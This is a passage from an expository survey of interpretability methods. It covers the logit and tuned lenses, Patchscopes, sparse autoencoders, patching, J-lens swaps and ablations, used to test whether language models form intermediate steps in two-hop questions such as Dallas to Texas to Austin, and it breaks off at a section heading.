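A lens needs no labels for Texas. At the end of a forward pass, a transformer normalises the last residual-stream vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the same operation to a middle layer ℓ:

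LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U.

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, this is equivalent to zeroing the later layers' contributions. The result is a ranking of words. If "Texas" ranks near the top at layer 15, the vector at that layer already points in a direction that would make the model say "Texas" if it were the final vector.

This procedure involves no fitting, so the lens cannot have learned geography. But a high rank for "Texas" does not show whether the model is holding Texas as an intermediate result or treating "Texas" as a possible next word, which later layers will reject in favour of "Austin".

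A low rank is even less informative, because middle layers may encode concepts differently from the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens's top word for BLOOM and OPT 125M was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some words over others, by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The equivalent difference between the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family was 0.0068 bits.

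They proposed the tuned lens as a correction. It first translates the vector with a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ that are specific to the layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct answer, training doesn't reward the lens for learning information the model hasn't learned. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens did. They also found that deleting the directions that most influenced the lens tended to affect the model disproportionately too.

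This training target is poorly suited to finding intermediate steps. On the Dallas prompt, the final output is "Austin", so training penalises a lens that shows "Texas" at layer 15. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares lenses on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps and confirms that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. The paper also introduces the Jacobian lens, which uses average causal effects instead of a fit to the output.

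The tuned lens could also make the answer appear before the model has computed it. Suppose layer 15 encodes Texas and the fact that the question is about a capital, but not yet "Austin". The translation matrix might turn Texas into a little support for "Austin", "Houston" and "Dallas", and turn *capital* into a little support for "Austin", "Sacramento" and "Albany". "Austin" would then rank first because it gets support from both. The lens would have combined the two facts into an answer, which is the step the researcher was hoping to see in the model.

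### Patchscopes

Patchscopes uses a language model to describe a vector in words. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and copies the vector at one layer and token. She then runs a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "The name of the state is x", replaces the placeholder's vector with the copied one, and lets the model continue the text. If it writes "Texas", she concludes that the copied vector encoded Texas.

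The vector, the second prompt and the rest of the model together produced "Texas". Because the rest of the model has also learned where Dallas is, a copied vector that encoded only Dallas could still lead a prompt asking for a state to elicit "Texas", with the step from Dallas to Texas taking place in the second run. The second prompt may also favour "Texas" whatever vector it receives. A researcher can check this by inserting vectors from unrelated prompts. Liu and colleagues warn that text generated from the early layers is noisy and may match the entity of interest by accident, so they filtered it and reported the results with and without the filter.

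Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much such descriptions depend on the model under study. They used two models with about eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, and asked for facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the describing model the original text and the question, with no activations. The baseline was right 64% of the time for Llama and 68% for Ministral, compared with 38% and 27% for Patchscopes. Patchscopes did worse even though the researchers inserted the vector at every layer in turn and counted a success if any output contained the answer.

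Next, they trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, which the describing model had never seen. Patchscopes got none of the answers right, and neither did Latent Interpretation Tuning, a related method that trains the describing model to answer questions about activations. They also tried the reverse, where only the describing model had learned the facts. Patchscopes then answered about 37% of the questions correctly, averaged over six attributes, compared with 35% when both models had learned the facts. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But when the describing model had learned the facts, it seems to have made almost no difference whether the target model had too.

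Researchers studying two-hop questions usually insert the vector into another run of the same model, so they do not face this mismatch in knowledge. But either run can supply "Texas", and they cannot tell from the output which one did.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

With a probe, the researcher has to decide in advance to look for Texas. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, without any labels. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few dictionary entries d_j, each multiplied by a strength z_j:

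x ≈ Σ z_j d_j + b.

The standard training objective minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher then reads the texts in which an entry is strongest. If they are all about Texas, she calls the entry a Texas feature. If its strength is high in the Dallas run, she reports that the feature was active.

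The label is therefore a summary of correlations, and SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations well, which is different from finding the concepts the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, each type accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were mainly the most common ones. The feature for a particular U.S. state may well be among the rarer ones, so failing to find it would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

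Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features were, 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features matched known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. This doesn't show that trained features are no better than random ones, because in one version each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point, so training could still change up to 36% of its squared length. But good scores on these tests cannot justify calling a feature "Texas".

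The tests used to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from the standard test suite and found that two could give an SAE lower scores the longer it trained. The most reliable measure used 113 datasets but still separated variants of the same design poorly.

How finely an SAE divides concepts also depends on its settings. It might produce one Texas feature or separate ones for Texan cities and Texan politics. Williams and colleagues point out that this variation is a defect only if there is a single correct decomposition, which they doubt. On their view, a researcher can choose whichever division best supports explanation and intervention, but must then show that it does.

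Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE to examine a probe that predicts from Gemma-2-9B's activations whether a factual statement is true. They ranked the SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features. Removing shared features changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The larger effect of the shared features was expected, since they were chosen partly for the answer's sensitivity to them. The small effect of the probe-only features is more informative, because they aligned closely with a successful probe. On held-out statements the difference was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, and the experiment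 covers only one model and one task. Tiwari and colleagues also cite a finding by Ma and colleagues that supposed "reasoning features" often respond to particular words rather than to reasoning.

### Which conditions decoding can meet

Decoding is well suited to testing the presence condition. A researcher may fit her probe to thousands of other runs, but she applies it to the vector from the run being studied, so a reliable positive result is evidence about that run. Patchscopes is the weakest method for this purpose because it adds a second run.

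Decoding can provide some of the evidence needed to meet the content condition. A researcher can test a Texas probe for sensitivity and specificity, including on questions where "Austin" is not the answer. If the probe passed, that would show that the vector carries information about Texas in particular, but not that the vector has the function of guiding behaviour, which Williams and colleagues require of a representation.

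The order condition is hard to test because the layer at which a concept first becomes readable depends on the decoding method. A sensitive probe might detect Texas at layer 8 and a lens only at layer 20. To compare Texas with "Austin", a researcher should use the same method for both and check that it detects both equally well. Even then, information may affect the output before it is easy to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the parts of the image containing objects could change the answer, even though these vectors held only weak traces of the count. Probes read the count from them with over 90% accuracy only in the final layers, where replacing them no longer had any effect. Similarly, in the pretrained models that Jiang studied, probes worked best several layers after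 the layer where deletion did the most damage.

Decoding alone cannot show that the use and transition conditions are met. A probe, a lens and a sparse feature may all indicate Texas in the same run, but they read the same vector and none changes it, so their agreement is not evidence that the model went from Texas to "Austin".

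## Do interventions show that the model uses an intermediate step?

Finding Texas in the activations of the Dallas run doesn't show that the model used it. To test this, a researcher can change the activations partway through a run, let the later layers continue from the altered values, and see how the answer is affected. Since she can run the same prompt with and without the change, she can be sure that the change caused any difference. She can be less sure exactly what she changed and what the model was doing before she interfered.

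### Patching, ablation and swaps

Patching replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another run. For example, a researcher could run the model on the Oakland version of the question, save the vector at layer 15 at the last word, and insert it at the same place in the Dallas run. If the model then answers "Sacramento", that vector carried something that determines the answer. It might have been California, or "Sacramento" itself if the model had already worked out the answer by layer 15.

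Ablation removes a component and puts nothing in its place. If d is a direction of length 1 that represents Texas, the researcher replaces h with h − (h · d)d, which has no component along d.

A swap exchanges one concept for another and leaves the rest of the activation alone. The swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* use directions from the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which gives each vocabulary word a direction at each layer, based on how activations there affect, on average, the words the model produces now or later. Let v_s be the direction of the concept to remove and v_t the direction of its replacement. The researcher makes them the two columns of a matrix V and computes

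c = V†h,

where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. The two numbers in c are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together come closest to h. Exchanging these numbers gives σ(c), and the new activation is

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c).

Suppose the residual stream held only three numbers, with h = (5, 0, 2). The Texas direction is (1, 0, 0) and the California direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). They overlap, as the directions for two U.S. states might. The third number encodes something else, such as that the question is about a capital.

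Only the California direction, of the two, has a nonzero second coordinate. The second coordinate of h is 0, so h has no California component, and the 5 in its first coordinate comes entirely from Texas. So c = (5, 0), σ(c) = (0, 5), and σ(c) − c = (−5, 5). Multiplying this difference by V gives −5(1, 0, 0) + 5(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−2, 4, 0), and adding the result to h gives (3, 4, 2).

| Edit | Resulting vector | Amount of Texas | Amount of California |
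|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| Ablate Texas | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Swap Texas and California | (3, 4, 2) | 0 | 5 |
| Swap at double strength | (1, 8, 2) | −5 | 10 |
| Patch in an Oakland vector | (3.6, 4.8, 1) | 0 | 6 |

The Oakland vector in the last row is also invented. Patching it in changes both the state and the third number, so the researcher could not tell which change affected the answer. The swap leaves the third number at 2. It also replaces Texas with exactly the same amount of California, which matters for one of the objections below. At double strength, the edit makes the amount of Texas negative.

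### The Dallas experiment

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested the Dallas prompt itself on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first used attribution graphs to find candidate steps.

A single neuron in a language model often does several unrelated jobs, so neurons are poor units for an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with 30 million features that are mostly inactive at any one time, to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls the result a "replacement model". For each prompt, the researchers kept Haiku's own attention patterns fixed and added error terms to make up the difference between the two models. They then drew a graph in which each node is an active feature and each edge is the effect of one feature on another. They deleted the nodes and edges that contributed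 little to the output and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, a group of "Dallas" features activates a group of "Texas" features. The "Texas" features combine with features for *capital* to promote features that make the model say "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model reasons in two steps here, but that a shortcut operates in parallel.

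The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by editing Haiku's own activations. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Haiku therefore seems to work out which state is involved separately from what kind of answer to give.

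The researchers ran the Oakland version of the prompt and noted which features represented California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This result bears directly on the transition condition because changing what the state represented changed the answer to match. The reasoning is not circular, because Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features from the texts that activate them, and fixed the labels and groups before measuring any edit's effects.

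The agreement between graph and experiment is less impressive for features inside the model than for its answers, because the researchers' editing technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, and some effects before that layer therefore match the graph automatically. So the researchers regard the effect on the model's output as the most important check.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also cautions that the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. That figure measures how often the method worked, not how often Haiku reasons in steps, since the graph could miss steps that occurred. The Dallas experiment shows that an intermediate state can control the answer in one run, but not how common this is.

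### J-lens swaps on many prompts

Later work has made such experiments easier to repeat on many prompts. A J-lens swap doesn't need a replacement model or hand-made groups, because the lens provides a direction for any single-token concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the logit lens and the tuned lens, by contrast, are mainly useful for reading activations rather than changing them.

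*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

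The same method works on steps that are not recalled facts. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", it wrote "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned word was already affecting the word before it. In another experiment, the model read a history of choices between A and B and was told that the last one had made it happy or, in a second version, sad. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch". Exchanging these between the two versions reversed the model's next choice in both.

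To measure how often swaps work, the researchers tested them on 50 two-hop prompts with known intermediates. They chose each replacement at random from the same category as the original and counted a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top answer. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Merely disrupting the model would rarely produce such answers, because a disrupted model could give many wrong numbers for a spider's legs, and only six would be correct for an ant.

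However, a swap could produce the right answer without changing an intermediate step. The direction for "spider" might overlap with the direction for "8", and the one for "ant" with the one for "6", so that swapping the animals also swaps the numbers. The researchers tested this by swapping the intermediates and the answers separately at different depths. If swapping the intermediates worked only because it also swapped the answers, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Instead, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is also evidence for the order condition, because the model was sensitive to the animal before it was sensitive to the number.

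Neel Nanda (2026), in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, considers a subtler alternative. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general direction for Frenchness with a direction for capital cities and get something close to "Paris", without identifying the country and then looking up its capital. Nanda thinks this unlikely, because swapping the intermediate (France) should then work about as well as swapping the answer (Paris), and in the relevant layers swapping the intermediate worked significantly better. But when Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried the method on another developer's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps did work about equally well on some prompts. The depth result therefore makes such overlap between intermediate and answer a poor explanation of the Claude results as a whole, but doesn't exclude it for every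 prompt or model.

### Is the J-lens direction the part that matters?

The J-lens is built from effects on the model's words, so unsurprisingly its directions can change those words. The researchers needed to show that they had changed the representation of the intermediate that the model was using, so they built another representation without the lens. To represent China, for instance, they averaged activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediates.

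They split each of these vectors into a J-space part, made from up to 25 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance. They then ran swaps on 90 two-hop prompts, using one part at a time.

| What they swapped | Share of answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the words themselves | 60% |
| J-space part of the separately built vector | 61% |
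| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

The 61% result shows that part of a vector found from the model's activations on relevant prompts works as well as a J-lens swap. This rules out the possibility that the swaps work only because the researchers inserted an arbitrary push towards certain words. The 28% result for the rest of the vector, which contains most of the variance, shows that not every direction that correlates with China has the same effect.

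The remainder still changed 28% of the answers. It might have affected the output without going through the J-space, or later layers might have used it to write the new country back into the J-space. The last row supports the second explanation, because blocking this write-back removed most of the effect.

One weakness of the 6% figure is that holding the J-space part at its original values blocks a route but also keeps the original country active there. If the remainder represented France while the J-space represented China, both might have influenced the answer, and China might have had the stronger effect. The result shows which part has more influence when they differ, but showing that the remainder contributes nothing when they agree would require a different test.

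### Readable information that a task does not use

In some tasks, a concept is clearly readable, but changing it doesn't affect the model's output. The J-lens researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They asked the model to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or detect whether the passage switched languages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks.

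For a Spanish passage, the researchers then swapped Spanish for French across the tokens of the question. The model said "French" when asked to name the language. It changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, and from the peseta to the franc when asked for the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted, although the swap should have made the surrounding language look French too.

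In the continuation task, the model did not need the representation of "Spanish" that the lens detected, so that representation is like the quiz contestant's idle picture of Texas. The model must still have used information about the language to write Spanish. One likely source of that information is the Spanish passage, which was still in the prompt.

Another experiment found information that the model used but the lens did not show. In fixed-width text, a model can learn roughly how many characters fit on a line and break lines accordingly. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages. When it simply continued the text, it broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

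When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed one answer from "46" to "65". They also asked for the first letter of the count, which required the model to work out the number without saying it. Numbers appeared at more positions than before, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", as expected for a number in the sixties.

The model may have been counting even though the J-lens found no count, because it can hold information in one form for routine use and convert it to another when a question requires it. The swaps also affected some tasks and not others, which is hard to explain if they simply force the model to say the new word.

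### What breaks when the J-space is ablated?

Swapping a concept tests whether it determines the answer, but not whether the model could answer without it. To test that, the J-lens researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position, in bands of layers of varying width. They kept the direction for any word that was among the model's ten most likely next words in an unmodified run, because removing those would have prevented the model from stating an answer it had already reached.

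The widest ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-hop questions from almost perfect to near zero. It changed predictions on ordinary text much less. The predictions it did change often depended on something the model had to gather from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After the ablation, the model still wrote a fluent and plausible continuation, but a more generic one.

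They then tested the ablations on fourteen tasks. Even the widest ablation had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. It reduced performance to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on two-hop questions, analogies, translation, summaries, trivia, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, as expected if writing a result down means the model need not hold it internally.

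The researchers see this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning, but there may be a simpler description. The tasks that the ablation impaired mostly require the model to produce its own words, while the others mostly require it to choose among options it has been shown or copy part of the text. One-step trivia questions are among the impaired tasks, even though they need no intermediate step. The ablation also removed ten directions at once, which on the Dallas prompt might include *capital* and *state* as well as Texas. The battery is therefore good evidence that these directions matter for some tasks, but weaker evidence that the model needs any particular intermediate step.

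### Evidence from other models and methods

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that used Google's Gemma-2-27B instead of Claude and did not use the J-lens. The researchers gave the model lists of pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and it had to infer that the next item was Ottawa, the capital of the country that contains Oshawa. Other lists paired universities or landmarks with capitals, or any of these with international calling codes. The bridge entity was always the country, which none of the lists named.

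The researchers patched the outputs of attention heads, the separate units that move information between positions, above the last token. They measured the effect by the difference between two answers' scores. If D is the original answer's lead over the new one before the patch, and D′ is its lead afterwards, the effect is

(D − D′) / D.

This is 0 if the patch has no effect, 1 if it makes the two answers equally likely, and more than 1 if it makes the new answer more likely than the original.

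Two heads in layer 24 stood out. The researchers ran the model on a list of calling codes ending with Oshawa, then copied the output of those heads into a run on a list of capitals ending with Florence. The correct answer to the second list is Rome, but the model now gave considerable probability to Ottawa, which was not the right answer to either list. The patch seems to have supplied Canada, while the second list determined that the answer should be a capital.

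When the researchers patched from lists of universities and calling codes into lists of cities and capitals, the answer for the new country entered the model's top ten at least 73% of the time and became the top answer more than 40% of the time. Before patching, it had typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Because the source run was about calling codes, the patch is less likely to contain the capital itself. But when the model processes "Oshawa", it might retrieve several facts about Canada at once, including its capital, and the patch could carry them all.

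The much smaller Gemma-2-2B was less accurate on these lists and had only a weaker, noisier version of the mechanism. A step found in one model may not occur in another.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applies the J-lens to two models that, unusually, pass activations through the same layers several times. Wang and Reid asked both models what currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. Italy occupied more and more of its J-space over successive loops, while "euro" became prominent early and then declined. Huginn wrongly answered the euro, and Italy hardly appeared in its J-space.

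Swapping the intermediate in two-hop questions succeeded in only 5 of 90 attempts in Huginn. This suggests that the test can fail when a model does not form the intermediate, as a useful test should. But Huginn responds to an edit only within about two passes through its repeated layers, so some of the failures may have occurred because the edits wore off.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the J-lens to models that answer questions about images. They found that changing an intermediate concept could redirect the answer to a question that needs several steps of reasoning. This is evidence that the effect is not limited to text, although their method shares some of the J-lens's assumptions.

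### Did the edit reveal the original route?

An edited vector might be one that no prompt would produce, in which case the later layers' response to it might show little about ordinary runs. Lindsey and colleagues had to inject features more strongly in some cases where the new concept was not a U.S. state, which suggests that those features fitted less naturally into the computation. Swaps at double strength raise the same concern. But damage to a model would not normally make it give the right number of legs for an ant, and the Gemma experiment used only head outputs from real runs. Unnatural edits can make the size of an effect misleading, but they do not explain why so many of the new answers fit the new concept exactly.

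An edit can also activate a pathway that the model was not using. Suppose a model answers the Dallas question from memory, but also has a general route from any state to its capital, which it uses on less familiar prompts. In the original run, the representation of Texas is active, but the memorised answer determines the output. If a researcher inserts a strong enough California signal, the general route might override the memorised answer and produce "Sacramento". The swap would succeed even though the original answer did not depend on Texas.

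An ordinary swap adds only as much California as it removes Texas. If that amount of California is enough to outweigh a memorised "Austin", the same amount of Texas was probably also pushing towards "Austin" before the swap, as long as the model treats the two states alike. This suggests that Texas contributed to the original answer, but it does not show that the model would have failed without Texas. The argument also does not hold for a double-strength swap.

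Removing Texas would test whether the model needed it, but other components may compensate for the loss. In an extreme case, Wang and Reid found that Ouro reconstructs the contents of its J-space on every loop, and an ablation had to cover all the remaining loops to work. In one of their experiments, removing ten directions had an effect but removing one did not. A standard transformer does not repeat its layers, but a later layer can still recover a concept from whatever an ablation left behind. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the concept.

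### How much does a successful intervention establish?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often draw stronger causal conclusions than their evidence allows. It uses a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that distinguishes three questions: what goes together, what happens if we change something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence about one question does not by itself support a claim about the next.

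A probe that finds Texas shows only an association. If ablating a circuit changes a model's answers, that supports a claim about the ablation's effect on the prompts tested, but it does not show that the circuit is the only one responsible or that it will matter on other prompts. Several explanations may predict the same results, and Joshi and colleagues think researchers should say which ones their experiments cannot tell apart. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

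In the Dallas case, a swap might exchange two states or two bundles of facts that include the states' capitals and largest cities. Either would change "Austin" to "Sacramento". The depth comparison and the Gemma experiment help because their results should differ depending on which explanation is correct. They narrow the range of explanations but still leave more than one.

The 70% success rate is an average over many runs, and Joshi and colleagues consider claims about what would have happened in a particular case largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about the edit itself, because a researcher can replay the Dallas run exactly, change one vector, and see what the model answers. Their doubt applies more to the description of the edit. To say that the model would have answered "Sacramento" if it had thought of California, the researcher also needs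 evidence that the new vector represents California in the model.

### Why do some swaps fail?

Even on the larger Claude models, 30% of the two-hop swaps did not produce the expected answer. In some of these runs the model may have answered without using the intermediate step, but a swap can also fail when the model did use it.

One reason is that the J-lens has directions only for single tokens, and a model may represent a concept with something that no single token captures. Huang and Wang found that their interventions generally became stronger when they used more words for each concept. Another reason is that J-lens directions are averages and contain errors. Nanda's review points out that these errors matter more for changing an activation than for reading it. An ablation may remove only part of the concept, and strengthening the ablation to compensate also adds more of the error.

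In a further experiment with Claude, the J-lens researchers used the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for different facts, including the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

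The poor results for number words have two possible explanations, and the swap results are consistent with both. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside the J-space in a form that does not match the words for them. In the second case, the model could have used the number as an intermediate step in every run where the swap failed.

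## Does the model always take intermediate steps, and in what order?

A swap can also fail because the model never took the step the researcher tried to change. If a model learned in training to go straight from a question to its answer, there is no bridge entity to swap. When a model does take intermediate steps, it might take them in a different order than a person would, or take several at once.

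### How a model can skip the bridge entity

Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so a model trained on those documents could learn a direct link between the two cities. It could also answer some questions correctly by guessing. For example, "the United States" is a good guess for any question about which country hosted an event.

To find out whether a model combined two facts, researchers can look for traces of both hops inside it, or ask questions that it could hardly answer without combining them. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for traces in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), and much of the later work builds on their tests. They gave three LLaMA-2 models 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

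For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the probability it gave the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then did the same for a prompt about the singer of "Thriller". If the model identifies the singer, the probability should be higher for "Superstition". At the most favourable layer, it was higher in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

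For the second hop, they tested whether a stronger representation of Stevie Wonder would help the model. If R(h) is the bridge entity's score for a vector h, they moved h slightly in the direction that raises R fastest,

h′ = h + α∇R(h),

and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, again compared with 50% by chance.

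About 40% of cases passed both tests, compared with 25% by chance. The rate varied widely between types of question. In the largest model, it was above 64% for 12 of the 52 types.

The second test counts any improvement, however small, and it measures what the model would do if it represented the bridge entity more strongly, not what it actually did. The results therefore don't show that the models reasoned in two steps 40% of the time. The two tests also don't seem to be passed by the same prompts. If the tests were unrelated, about 45% of cases in the smallest model would pass both (0.71 × 0.64), and the highest observed figure was 46%. This comparison is rough because each figure comes from whichever layer gave the best result. But if some prompts triggered a two-step route and others did not, we would expect more cases to pass both tests.

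### Questions without shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept a question only if its subject and answer never appeared in the same document. They also excluded questions that a model could still answer after they removed the subject. They then measured how often each of 41 models answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, counting only questions where the model knew both separate facts.

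The results depended mostly on the kind of bridge entity. When it was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 82.6% correctly and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born, they answered 6.7% and 5.7% correctly. Their overall scores were low, at 8.4% and 7.6%, mainly because 6,975 of the questions go through a year and only 166 through a country. GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall when it could write out its reasoning.

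Yang and colleagues also checked an older set of questions about celebrities. In 85% of them, the subject and the answer appeared together somewhere in a single public collection of training text. All 468 pairs did for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, which most resemble the Dallas question. Models scored about three times as high on average when the researchers built a set like SOCRATES without the precautions.

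A shared document lets a model learn a shortcut but doesn't guarantee that it will. A model that has learned one may also use the bridge entity, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did on the Dallas prompt.

Some of the clearest evidence that models can combine facts comes from OLMo 7B, because researchers can inspect all of its training data in order. Yang and colleagues found 110 cases where OLMo learned both facts needed to answer a two-hop question, the subject and answer never appeared together in its training data, and it did not seem to be guessing. It answered the question correctly at some point in 13 of these cases, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the separate facts first. So OLMo occasionally combined facts that it had learned separately.

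### Direct and compositional processing

Even when a model has never seen the subject and answer together, it may not need the bridge entity. Suppose training has arranged the vectors for landmarks and cities so that the same shift leads from each landmark to the capital of its country. If e(x) is the input vector for a landmark x, u(y) is the output vector for the capital y, and v is the shift, then

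u(y) ≈ e(x) + v.

A model could apply v to an unfamiliar landmark and arrive near the right capital without identifying the country.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) investigated when models take intermediate steps. It used 18 tasks that apply one function and then another, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birth year. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input but did not state the task, because a phrase like "the birth year of the director of" might encourage the model to work in steps.

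They used the logit lens to track the intermediate value, mainly in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. They considered only cases where the model could perform each function separately and also got the whole task right. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite nearly always appeared first. For "bogus", for example, "authentic" would appear before "auténtico". In the film task, they almost never found any sign of the director before the birth year. Adding 100 to a number and doubling the result gave mixed results.

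The researchers then fitted the best single shift v for each task, using 100 examples, and measured how well it predicted the answers to the remaining examples. Tasks where the shift worked better showed weaker signs of an intermediate value. This relationship accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65), and the average across five models was similar. The presence of an intermediate value was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so a model that skips the step may be just as accurate.

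Khandelwal and Pavlick also report that 82% of examples fell near one extreme or the other, but this is weak evidence that a model either takes the step or doesn't. They scored each example by the reciprocal of the intermediate value's best rank among all the words in the vocabulary. A score of at least 0.5 means the value ranked first or second, and a score below 0.1 means it ranked eleventh or lower. The middle range covers only eight of many thousands of ranks, so few examples would fall there even if the strength of the intermediate value varied smoothly.

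The model may have represented a director even if the logit lens doesn't show one. To test this further, the researchers took a vector from one task and inserted it into another that shares its first function. For example, they could take the vector for "philosophical" from the German version of the opposites task and insert it into the Spanish version while the model was processing "bogus". In examples with a visible intermediate value, this made the original answer much less likely and the Spanish for "practical" somewhat more likely. The effects were smaller in examples without one, but the researchers inserted the vector where visible intermediate values usually peak, and a hidden one might be somewhere else.

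### The hop-aligned hypothesis

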